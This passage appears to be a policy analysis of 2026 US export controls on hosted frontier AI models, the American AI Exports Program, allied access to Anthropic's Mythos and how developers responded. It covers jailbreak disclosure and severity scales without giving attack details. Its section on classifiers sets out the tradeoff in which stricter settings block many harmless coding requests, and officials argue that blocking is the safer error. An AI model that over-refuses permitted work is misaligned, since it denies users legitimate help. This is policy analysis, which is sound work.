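Officials also defend their decision to block access first, arguing that this is the safer error when the facts are unclear. A shipment of chips takes days to cross an ocean, and customs officers can stop it at a port. But a jailbreak may be a few lines of text, which anyone can post on a forum and every reader can try at once. Publishing a draft rule and inviting comments usually takes months, and by then attackers could have collected answers that nobody could take back. If officials block a model by mistake, they can restore it later.

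In the hours before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had tense calls with senior officials including Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Politico reporting summarised in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. One official said, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

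Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to issue an is-informed letter (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping their review saves time but excludes the people most likely to notice a mistake.

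The argument for speed is strongest in the first few days. It is weaker for an order that lasted 18 days and had no end date, because officials had time to explain their reasons by the second week. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) what evidence he had relied on, what would persuade him to lift the order, and whether he had followed the notice and review process in the Export Control Reform Act.

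Days before the order, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. Rozenshtein notes that he also wanted protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Both sides therefore accept that someone in government should be able to stop a launch, but they differ over how much proof and procedure should come first. When a Republican on the committee asked about this in July, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

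### Why officials do not leave the decision to the company

Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Behind the accusation is a familiar argument from economics, which would apply to any developer. The company collects the revenue from a foreign launch, while strangers bear most of the damage if an attacker misuses the model. Suppose the launch earns *r*, the chance of a serious attack is *q*, the attack would cost *H*, and the company would pay a share *s* of that cost. A company that looks only at the money will launch whenever

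*r* > *s* × *q* × *H*.

A hypothetical launch earns a company $200 million and carries a 2% chance of an attack that causes $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $400 million, but if the company would pay a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $40 million, so it launches. The launch might still be worthwhile overall, because customers also benefit from the model, but the company can go ahead without finding out whether it is.

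Officials thought Anthropic had behaved this way. The Decoder reports that they complained the company launched Fable 5 without waiting for the review body planned under the executive order of 2 June, and several sources told Fox Business that the government had described the launch as the order's first test case. The complaint is a little unfair, because the scheme was voluntary and the agencies had 60 days to design it, so waiting could have delayed the launch by about two months. Anthropic had also kept Mythos Preview off the general market before any official asked it to, so it had not always put sales first.

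Fear of blame may make officials too strict about foreign access, just as revenue may make companies too lenient. Officials would take much of the blame for an attack they could have prevented, but very little if a hospital in Seoul went without a useful tool.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

The experts, in their open letter, and the four House members asked why the government restricted only Anthropic's models if others had similar abilities. In June, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on the others. Kessler responded a month later by calling the restrictions a step towards objective standards for the whole government, Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*. He also told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

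The request to OpenAI two weeks after the order partly supports him, because it shows that officials were also cautious about the next model with comparable abilities. Each is-informed letter goes to a single company, so one company had to receive the first. But a warning to the industry does not set a standard, and the White House has kept secret the framework that might contain one.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models, but the company refused to permit their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California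 ruled in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had argued that it would have reached the same judgment about the risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without commenting publicly.

The government did better in September, when an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. The judges held, by two votes to one, that the law covers what a supplier does to its product, whatever its motives, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon's spokesman said the decision "completely validates the Department's position" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic has challenged it.

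Those cases concerned the Pentagon's measures. A different department issued the June order, though some evidence suggests the two are linked. Hegseth celebrated the order, and officials justified it partly by saying they no longer trusted Anthropic, which was also the Pentagon's main remaining reason in the California case. But the warning came from Amazon, which has a large stake in Anthropic's success. The White House had been repairing relations since April because agencies wanted to use Mythos, and Commerce lifted its order within three weeks, whereas Trump and Hegseth had meant the Pentagon's measures to be permanent. Retaliation alone probably does not explain the June order, though officials who already distrusted Anthropic may have given the company less time to answer.

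## The case for supplying allies and exporting widely

For 18 days, the Commerce Department took applications for a program to increase foreign use of American AI while Lutnick's order on Anthropic was in force. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the order and the department stopped taking applications. The department's reasons for promoting AI exports have as much to do with China and national security as its reasons for restricting them.

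### What a government gains from foreign users

A health ministry that adopts an AI model writes software around it and trains staff to use it, so switching later is expensive and the first seller has an advantage. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that takes a hard line on China, supported export promotion for this sort of reason. Its *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a comment to the Commerce Department, called the policy a chance for the United States to "cement its lead over China". Feith used the same lead as a reason to withhold chips from Chinese companies, which is compatible with promoting exports to other buyers.

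Supporters also think there is little time to act. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models now account for most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many models.

Exports can also spread American rules. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) set the goal of having American "AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. Under the scheme that followed, sellers must say which American cybersecurity standards, or comparable ones, their product meets. A foreign ministry that buys the product may then follow the American standard without a parliamentary vote.

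Supplying allies with models for cyberdefence also helps the supplier. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Japanese banks use much of the same software as American ones. If a bank in Osaka finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, customers in Ohio get the fix too. This is the most direct reply to the case for restriction, because the same cyber abilities become a reason to include allies. The argument applies only to users who report the flaws they find, so it supports vetted access more than open sale.

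Foreign users also give a government bargaining power. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance control over technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals between countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule but kept all three aims. On 23 November the Commerce Department (2026) said it would authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. The department noted that the deal followed Qatar's agreement in May 2025 to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States. Qatar must meet security requirements covering remote access and customer checks, and American companies will operate the data centres that receive 200,000 of the chips. The agreement covers chips rather than hosted models,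 but whoever controls those data centres will have a large say in which models run there.

### The American AI Exports Program

Executive Order 14320, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages, which include everything from chips to finished applications. The department did not invite proposals until 1 April 2026. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported that delay and some confusion had marred the rollout.

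The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security, and applications for a particular use such as healthcare or farming. Few companies make all five, so companies apply as a consortium led by one of them, called the anchor member. A foreign buyer can still take only some of the layers.

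The anchor member must be an American company with no foreign parent. Commerce normally expects at least 51% of the hardware's value to be American, and Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. As an exception, an American company can include a foreign open-weight model, such as a French one, if it handles the deployment and support itself. It can't include a Chinese model, and companies from China or any other "country of concern" can't join a consortium or work as its subcontractors.

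Commerce can make exceptions for foreign companies that it designates "National Champion Enterprises". Such a company can supply the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its own country. A Korean developer might therefore provide the model in a package for Korea but not in one for Vietnam. (Newspapers have used "national champions" for the American companies in the programme, which is almost the opposite of the official meaning.)

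If Commerce approves a package, it adds it to a "menu" that American diplomats and trade officials show to foreign buyers. The sellers may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licence applications, and priority when officials refer them to federal lenders. They can also ask for loans, guarantees or insurance against political risk, but Commerce does not promise any of these or the approval of a licence. Much of this help is more useful to a company building a data centre than to one selling hosted access, such as OpenAI, which can sign up a foreign firm without a federal loan.

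### What the programme has produced so far

The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It had hoped to check each one within 14 working days and decide within another 60 days, which would have meant answers by late September. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead these consortia, some with more than one package.

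Salesforce, the American business software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Salesforce's own cloud system and offers AI agents based on its own models or other companies'. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it could probably have found foreign buyers without being on the list.

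Winter-Levy and Tawil had warned about this in June in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026). They want the government to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Commerce's terms partly address their concern. Applicants must identify their foreign competitors, and they have a stronger case in markets where American help could turn a buyer away from Chinese technology. But applicants do not have to name a buyer, so officials chose the first packages without knowing which sales their help would change. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, recommends setting benchmarks for the programme's success and letting American companies take part without forming a consortium.

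Commerce was due to make a related change on 30 November by opening a second, "on-demand" round for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal. They need to offer only the layers that the deal requires, which should suit a developer that sells only a model. The round should also make the programme easier to judge, since each application will concern an actual buyer. Sixteen months after the executive order, though, the programme's main result was a list of approved sellers, and being on the list does not guarantee a contract. The Qatar deal is much more concrete, but Commerce did not present it as part of the programme.

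### How Japan was promised Mythos

Japan's government asked the US government to give Japan's three largest banks access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and on 12 May 2026 the banks' representatives met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Japan. About two weeks earlier, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to 70 more organisations.

Reports the next day differed on how firm an answer the banks had received. CNA's *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* cited a Nikkei newspaper report that MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho would have access as early as the end of May, and that Bessent had probably told them so. In CNA's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, a person with direct knowledge gave a similar date. But Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* said only that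 the American side would "positively consider" the request.

On 22 May, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, described a firmer and wider promise. She said Bessent had promised access within two weeks to Japan's government as well as its financial institutions, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*, a Kyodo News report. The same day, Japan's financial regulator urged institutions to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, including by considering whether they might have to suspend their systems.

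These reports show only that access had been promised. As of 22 May, Katayama still expected it later that month. The banks may have been among the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing on 2 June, which it did not name. In August, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reported that Japanese banks were working with Anthropic and Google to use frontier models against cyberattacks. That makes it more likely that some of them received Mythos, though Anthropic also sells other models that can help with security.

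It is uncertain whether the Japanese banks received Mythos Preview, the model they were promised. If they did, the June order let them keep it but barred them from moving to its successor, Mythos 5, without a licence. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, so it is more doubtful that the banks got it soon.

On Bessent's word, a Japanese minister announced when Anthropic's product would arrive, while Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. There is no sign that Bessent ordered the company to serve the banks. Anthropic had its own plans to expand to banks in Europe and Britain, and it may well have wanted to serve Japan too for commercial reasons. Bessent could remove the political obstacle and take some of the credit.

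### Priority for intelligence partners

Japan got its promise through a meeting with a minister, an approach that works poorly for countries with less influence in Washington. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has argued that Australia and other intelligence partners should have priority access to frontier models.

The security case is strongest for the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Australian agencies hold American secrets, so a weakness in an Australian network can expose them. The partners have long vetted people to handle each other's secrets, and could use similar checks for access to a model. A government could then rely on an ally's checks instead of treating every foreign person as a stranger, which is what Lutnick did in June.

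Giving intelligence partners priority would leave out some important allies. Japan is not in the Five Eyes, although its banks are closely connected to the American financial system. A rule based on what would happen if a network failed might give a Japanese clearing bank access before an Australian tax office. Under either rule, an ally would at least know where it stood, unlike under the White House's secret framework.

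### Can a government force a company to supply foreigners?

None of the American measures described so far legally requires a developer to serve foreign users. Companies apply to the Exports Program if they want its help, and Bessent acted as a broker. The binding orders have all restricted access. Export law would be little use for compelling access, because the Export Control Reform Act lets officials forbid exports or attach conditions to them, but not force a company to sell.

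The most plausible American power is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew periodically. It lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts and fulfil them ahead of others when necessary for national defence. The act's definition of national defence includes military or critical infrastructure assistance to a foreign nation, so a president could try to make a developer put the defence of Japanese power stations ahead of its ordinary customers. Under the regulations, however, a supplier may reject an order for a service it does not perform, and a developer could argue that it has never offered a model without applying its own safeguards or choosing who can use it.

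The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a worse fit. It lets a president "direct and compel" some dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. It also exempts informational materials, which might include a model's answers.

EU law contains a limited duty to serve customers in other countries. Under the 2018 regulation on geo-blocking, a company that sells online services in the EU generally can't refuse a Portuguese customer what it offers a German one. The rule only covers discrimination within the single market, so a developer can avoid it by not selling in the EU at all.

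A government would rarely need to force developers to sell abroad, since most want foreign customers. The most likely exception is a shortage of computing capacity, when an ally's security agency might need the same chips as a better-paying customer. Even then, the government could buy the capacity and give it to the ally.

### Promoting dependence while keeping the power to cut it off

On Monday 16 November, the Commerce Department named the packages that American officials would offer to buyers in countries such as Indonesia. That Thursday, it published a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report on the chips. An Indonesian ministry can therefore avoid the licence requirement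 by letting an American company run its data centre, which makes the ministry more dependent on the United States.

A buyer's willingness to rely on an American model depends on what it would lose in a cut-off. Suppose an Indonesian hospital group would gain $5 million a year by choosing an American model over the next best one, but a sudden ban would cost it $50 million. The American model is worth choosing if the group thinks the chance of a ban is below 10% a year. If a ban on another country leads the group to raise its estimate from 2% to 12%, the American company loses the sale. The group could also pay for a backup, which would make a ban less costly but would also reduce Washington's leverage over the group. Each time Washington cuts off access, it therefore makes other customers less willing to depend on American models. India is already hedging against heavy reliance on American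 technology, according to Just Security.

In line with Feith's testimony, defenders of the policy can answer that restriction and promotion apply to different people. They could also point to arms sales, where countries buy American fighter jets knowing that Washington controls the spare parts, and many think the jets and the alliance are worth the risk.

This is a good answer for a policy that treats allies and adversaries differently, but the June order treated them the same. The comparison with jets also works less well for hosted models, because a jet can still fly for a while without new parts, whereas a hosted model can stop working within hours. An air force usually has years of contracts and formal agreements supporting its purchase, while a hospital that uses a hosted model may have only a subscription.

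IFP proposes placing more of the equipment in the buyer's country and using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it. It also recommends giving countries the means to test the models for themselves. These measures would help a buyer worried about spying or hidden flaws more than one worried about losing access, because the US government could still order an American operator to switch off servers in the buyer's country.

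If customers know when a government will cut off access, it can probably keep that power without scaring most of them away. It could promise allies notice except in an emergency, or exempt their hospitals and power companies in advance. But the benefits Commerce lists for the Exports Program all go to the sellers. A foreign buyer that chooses a package from the menu gets no assurance from Washington that the service will continue.

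## What developers want and how they responded

American developers, like their foreign customers, want to know when the U.S. government will cut off access. They also want to sell as widely as they can under the same rules as their competitors. If the government blocks a model, they want it to use a power Congress has defined and to show technical evidence.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the order was binding but thought one narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It wanted any power to block models to be part of a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic did not complain that the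 order treated foreigners differently from Americans.

Two weeks later OpenAI announced its limited launch in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, writing "We believe in broad access". The company did not want the government's involvement in choosing customers to become "the long-term default", because this kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". It went along with the request because it thought this was the surest way to a wide launch within weeks, and it wanted a repeatable process for later models.

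Timing matters so much to developers because a model is only briefly the newest on the market. OpenAI's preview began 17 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, and the order restricted Fable 5 for 18 days.

### Why Anthropic saw no contradiction

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block AI models two days before it blocked Anthropic's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He wanted qualified outsiders to test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, officials could block a launch or reverse one. Amodei told ABC News that he wanted officials to use this power "in a narrow way" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario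 Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*).

Anthropic's proposed rules, summarized in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used in training. The developer would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

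The June order resembled this proposal in that the government stopped a model because of a cyber risk. Anthropic saw no contradiction because officials had acted without an independent assessment, a written explanation of the danger or a law designed for the purpose. Its own proposal would also make no distinction by nationality, so a model too dangerous to launch would be unavailable to Americans too.

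Amodei's proposal suits a planned launch better than an emergency. Someone may find a serious jailbreak three days after a launch, and his essay sets no deadline for the outside assessment. Officials who feared an imminent attack would still want a way to suspend the model before studying it. Anthropic could accept a short suspension if the law required officials to give their evidence within days, but Amodei did not propose this.

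Amodei also has reservations about exporting widely. He criticises treating AI as trade policy aimed at spreading American technology around the world, an aim close to the Commerce Department's stated purpose for its exports programme. He would prefer a coalition of democracies that share chips and the benefits of AI with each other and deny chips to adversaries. Either policy would benefit customers in allied democracies, such as a bank in Osaka.

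### Complying without going to court

Shutting down both models everywhere removed the risk of penalties and left Anthropic's older models on sale. But Anthropic lost its American sales of Fable 5, which the order did not directly forbid, and angered customers who had built the model into their work. With a voluntary withdrawal that afternoon, Anthropic would have lost the same sales at first but, if the withdrawal had satisfied officials, kept more control over when to relaunch.

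HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that during the shutdown Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to help it comply. With that information, Anthropic could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign nationals. This would protect its American revenue, but it would also make such an order easier for Washington to issue, because fewer American customers would complain.

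Anthropic had arguments for a lawsuit. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who receives an answer never sees the model's weights or source code, so the service may not count as releasing technology. The company had also shown that it was willing to sue the government when it challenged the Pentagon's measures. According to EFF, a digital rights group, those measures would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars if a court had not suspended them.

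Anthropic had different reasons to settle the two disputes. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude in ways the company had refused on principle. But Commerce wanted a security problem fixed, which Anthropic could do without giving up anything it had publicly defended. Fortune (2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once their concerns were addressed. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, and a long court case over its newest products would have been awkward to explain to investors.

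On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown of "significant progress" in talks that Albergotti and Smith describe as intense and daily. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results from cooperation than from litigation. One case is thin evidence for that, and this one also involved litigation. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech had sued three days before Lutnick's letter and signalled that it would ask for an injunction. Commerce may therefore have had another reason to settle. By not suing, Anthropic got its models back quickly, but it gave up the chance to win a ruling that would stop officials from sending the same kind of letter again.

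### More refusals and new promises

Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says it stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

However, it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. This "safety margin" was larger than for any earlier model, and users had complained about it before the order.

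A small change in a classifier's setting can affect many people. Suppose a classifier screens a million coding requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A stricter setting stops 99 of the attacks instead of 95, but it wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless requests instead of 1%. The developer blocks about 10,000 more harmless requests to stop four more attacks, or about 2,500 for each additional attack stopped.

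Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier probably mattered more for showing that Anthropic would act on the government's complaint than for fixing a weakness.

The promises the company made on 30 June may burden it more in the long run. For new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the models and their safeguards, and its staff will work alongside government testers. It will tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks and show them its reports on malicious users before publication. It also promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

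Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of joint testing, so Anthropic gave up less than the list suggests. But the company did not say how much computing time it would provide, and chips running government tests cannot serve paying customers at the same time. The commitments it made to secure Fable 5's return also cover future models.

### OpenAI's customer list

OpenAI avoided an order by letting officials see its list of early customers. Quartz reports that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". In its public announcement, the company said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes something between approval and notification, in which OpenAI sends names and officials give feedback.

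OpenAI was still choosing its customers if officials only commented on the names, but if officials had to approve each customer, they were running a licensing system without a licensing law. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, takes the second view and calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. A customer whom officials reject has no published criteria to check and no way to appeal. This is a particular problem for foreign companies, which may have nobody in Washington to ask.

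The arrangement let OpenAI begin selling its strongest model without a binding restriction, and some of the partners could reach it through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI lost a few weeks of sales to everyone else, which may be small compared with Anthropic's losses from the order. The arrangement may also lead officials to expect a customer list next time. OpenAI still needed permission to add customers when Altman mildly criticized the process, writing publicly that it "isn't quite" what the company considered optimal.

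### A shared scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic disagreed in June about how serious a jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure one. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
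- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon that gain could cause harm. In a fuller draft that Anthropic published after the relaunch, reviewers add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign CJS-0.

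Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw when no other tool could find it would have rated as serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same work, so the Amazon finding would also score zero. Officials would presumably reject that score. The scale would therefore have narrowed the June dispute to one question that both sides could test, but would not have settled it.

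Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools is a reasonable way to judge how much one more jailbreak helps an attacker, but it lets one careless developer lower the standard for the whole industry. If that developer launches a powerful model with poor safeguards, the model becomes an existing tool, and jailbreaks of everyone else's models score lower.

Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before launch. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity and set their own timetable for repairs. A common severity scale will not change that if developers still assign the scores.

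The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published version 1.0 of a jailbreak rating framework in November. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the framework scores four components from 0 to 3 and that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Ferreira likens it to the rating system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the effort now includes Anthropic's main competitor. Developers concede little by supporting the scale. Anthropic promised to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock and to respond at once to the worst, but a government that adopted the scale would find it harder to recall a model over a low-scoring jailbreak.

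### Bans that developers chose themselves

Developers were refusing some foreign customers well before the June order. In June 2024 OpenAI told programmers in China that it would start blocking their use of its API, to enforce an existing policy. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the starting date as 9 July and lists Russia, Iran and North Korea among the other countries OpenAI did not support. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* explains that China already blocked the ChatGPT app, but programmers there had used the API to get around the block.

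OpenAI gave no specific reason. Its Chinese competitors Alibaba and Zhipu AI posted notices inviting the affected developers to switch to their products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China’s Access to Its AI Tools*.

Anthropic's ban of September 2025 depends on who owns the customer. Anthropic already refused to serve users in China, but Chinese firms could sign up through subsidiaries in countries such as Singapore. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed the service to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a place Anthropic does not serve, wherever the organisation itself operates. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

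Anthropic gave three reasons. Chinese law can force a firm to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its managers want. A subsidiary might use Claude to build products for China's military. It might also use Claude's answers to train a rival model and then compete with American and allied technology companies. The first two reasons concern security, and the third also concerns Anthropic's own sales.

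The rule could reduce Anthropic's revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). The article calls it the first public ban by a major American AI company based on foreign ownership. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had blocked access there the year before.

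Some Chinese companies found ways around the rule. Free Press Journal reports that a Financial Times investigation in July 2026 found that Ant, the payments company, had given employees Claude accounts through its Singapore entity. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* says ByteDance let engineers expense personal subscriptions, though it did not provide accounts, and that the engineers connected through virtual private networks that hid their location. Other users got access through cloud companies. Anthropic responded by tightening enforcement.

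Anthropic's enforcement has also caused problems. Its programming tool, Claude Code, reportedly contained hidden code that could flag users in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. An Anthropic employee described the code as a March experiment against account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had since replaced it. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude Code, as The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* reports. Anthropic had accused Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distillation, and by the summer it was also trying to keep Alibaba's engineers off Claude.

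### Which principles cost the companies money

Any company with something to sell would want wide access and predictable launches. The demand for equal rules suited Anthropic in June, when only its models were under an order. But by then it had accepted a stricter rule on Chinese-owned firms than its competitors for nine months. According to Free Press Journal, Anthropic says it is the only frontier company with such a rule, so a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore could take its business to a rival.

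Critics are most suspicious of the request for a blocking power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that some would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* makes that accusation in its subtitle. The accusation is weakened by the thresholds, which exempt start-ups and apply to Anthropic itself. But the rules would be a heavier burden for a company that had just passed $500 million in AI revenue, because testing and security cost about the same for developers of any size and would take a larger share of its income. Anthropic would also gain if its rivals had to pay for precautions that it already takes.

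The restrictions Anthropic adopted without a government order are the best evidence that it puts some principles above sales. It held back Mythos Preview, and in 2025 it turned away Chinese-owned customers. It also requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, even though it says this "carries real costs" with them. A reputation for caution may help Anthropic sell to banks and governments, which would offset some of the lost revenue.

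OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. It never explained its 2024 block, and it limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. It spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks before the preview, but a developer that wants to launch widely has good reason to do that anyway.

The cost of Anthropic's ownership rule is uncertain. The estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars dates from the week the company announced the rule, before anyone knew how many customers would leave. Some evidently stayed. ByteDance was reimbursing its engineers' subscriptions, so Anthropic was still earning money from a company it had publicly refused to serve.

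## What foreign customers and governments want

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to the June order by telling Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". He also called the order a further reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

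The two complaints lead to different policies. Equal treatment means getting American models at the same time and on the same terms as American customers. Sovereignty here means having AI that no foreign government can withdraw. More access to American models would make Europe more dependent on them, and a European model that arrives in 2030 would not help a bank find its security flaws this year.

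### Who asked for Mythos and what they got

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was at first the only organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). On 16 April, an Anthropic executive said UK financial institutions would get the model within a week, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported.

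At the end of May, UK banks were still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic was willing to share it but that access had got "caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. Seers writes in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that by mid-July a very small number of banks in Britain had the model, mainly the UK operations of American lenders. The big British lenders had no date for getting it. A bank's parent company seems to have mattered more than where its computers were. OpenAI had meanwhile offered nine UK financial institutions its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, according to Miller (2026) in *The Cybersecurity AI Challenge Facing UK Banks and the Role of OpenAI*.

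Euro-area banks had no access to Mythos in mid-May, when large American banks were already repairing scores of weaknesses it had found. CNA's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks* reports that Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the lack of access put the ECB at a disadvantage in studying defences. Frank Elderson, who helps run the ECB's banking supervision, told banks that lack of access was no excuse for waiting. Becker (2026) writes in *EZB* that Elderson wanted them to search for flaws with the AI tools they already had. Anthropic did not name the organisations it added to Glasswing in June, so some euro-area banks may have received the model since.

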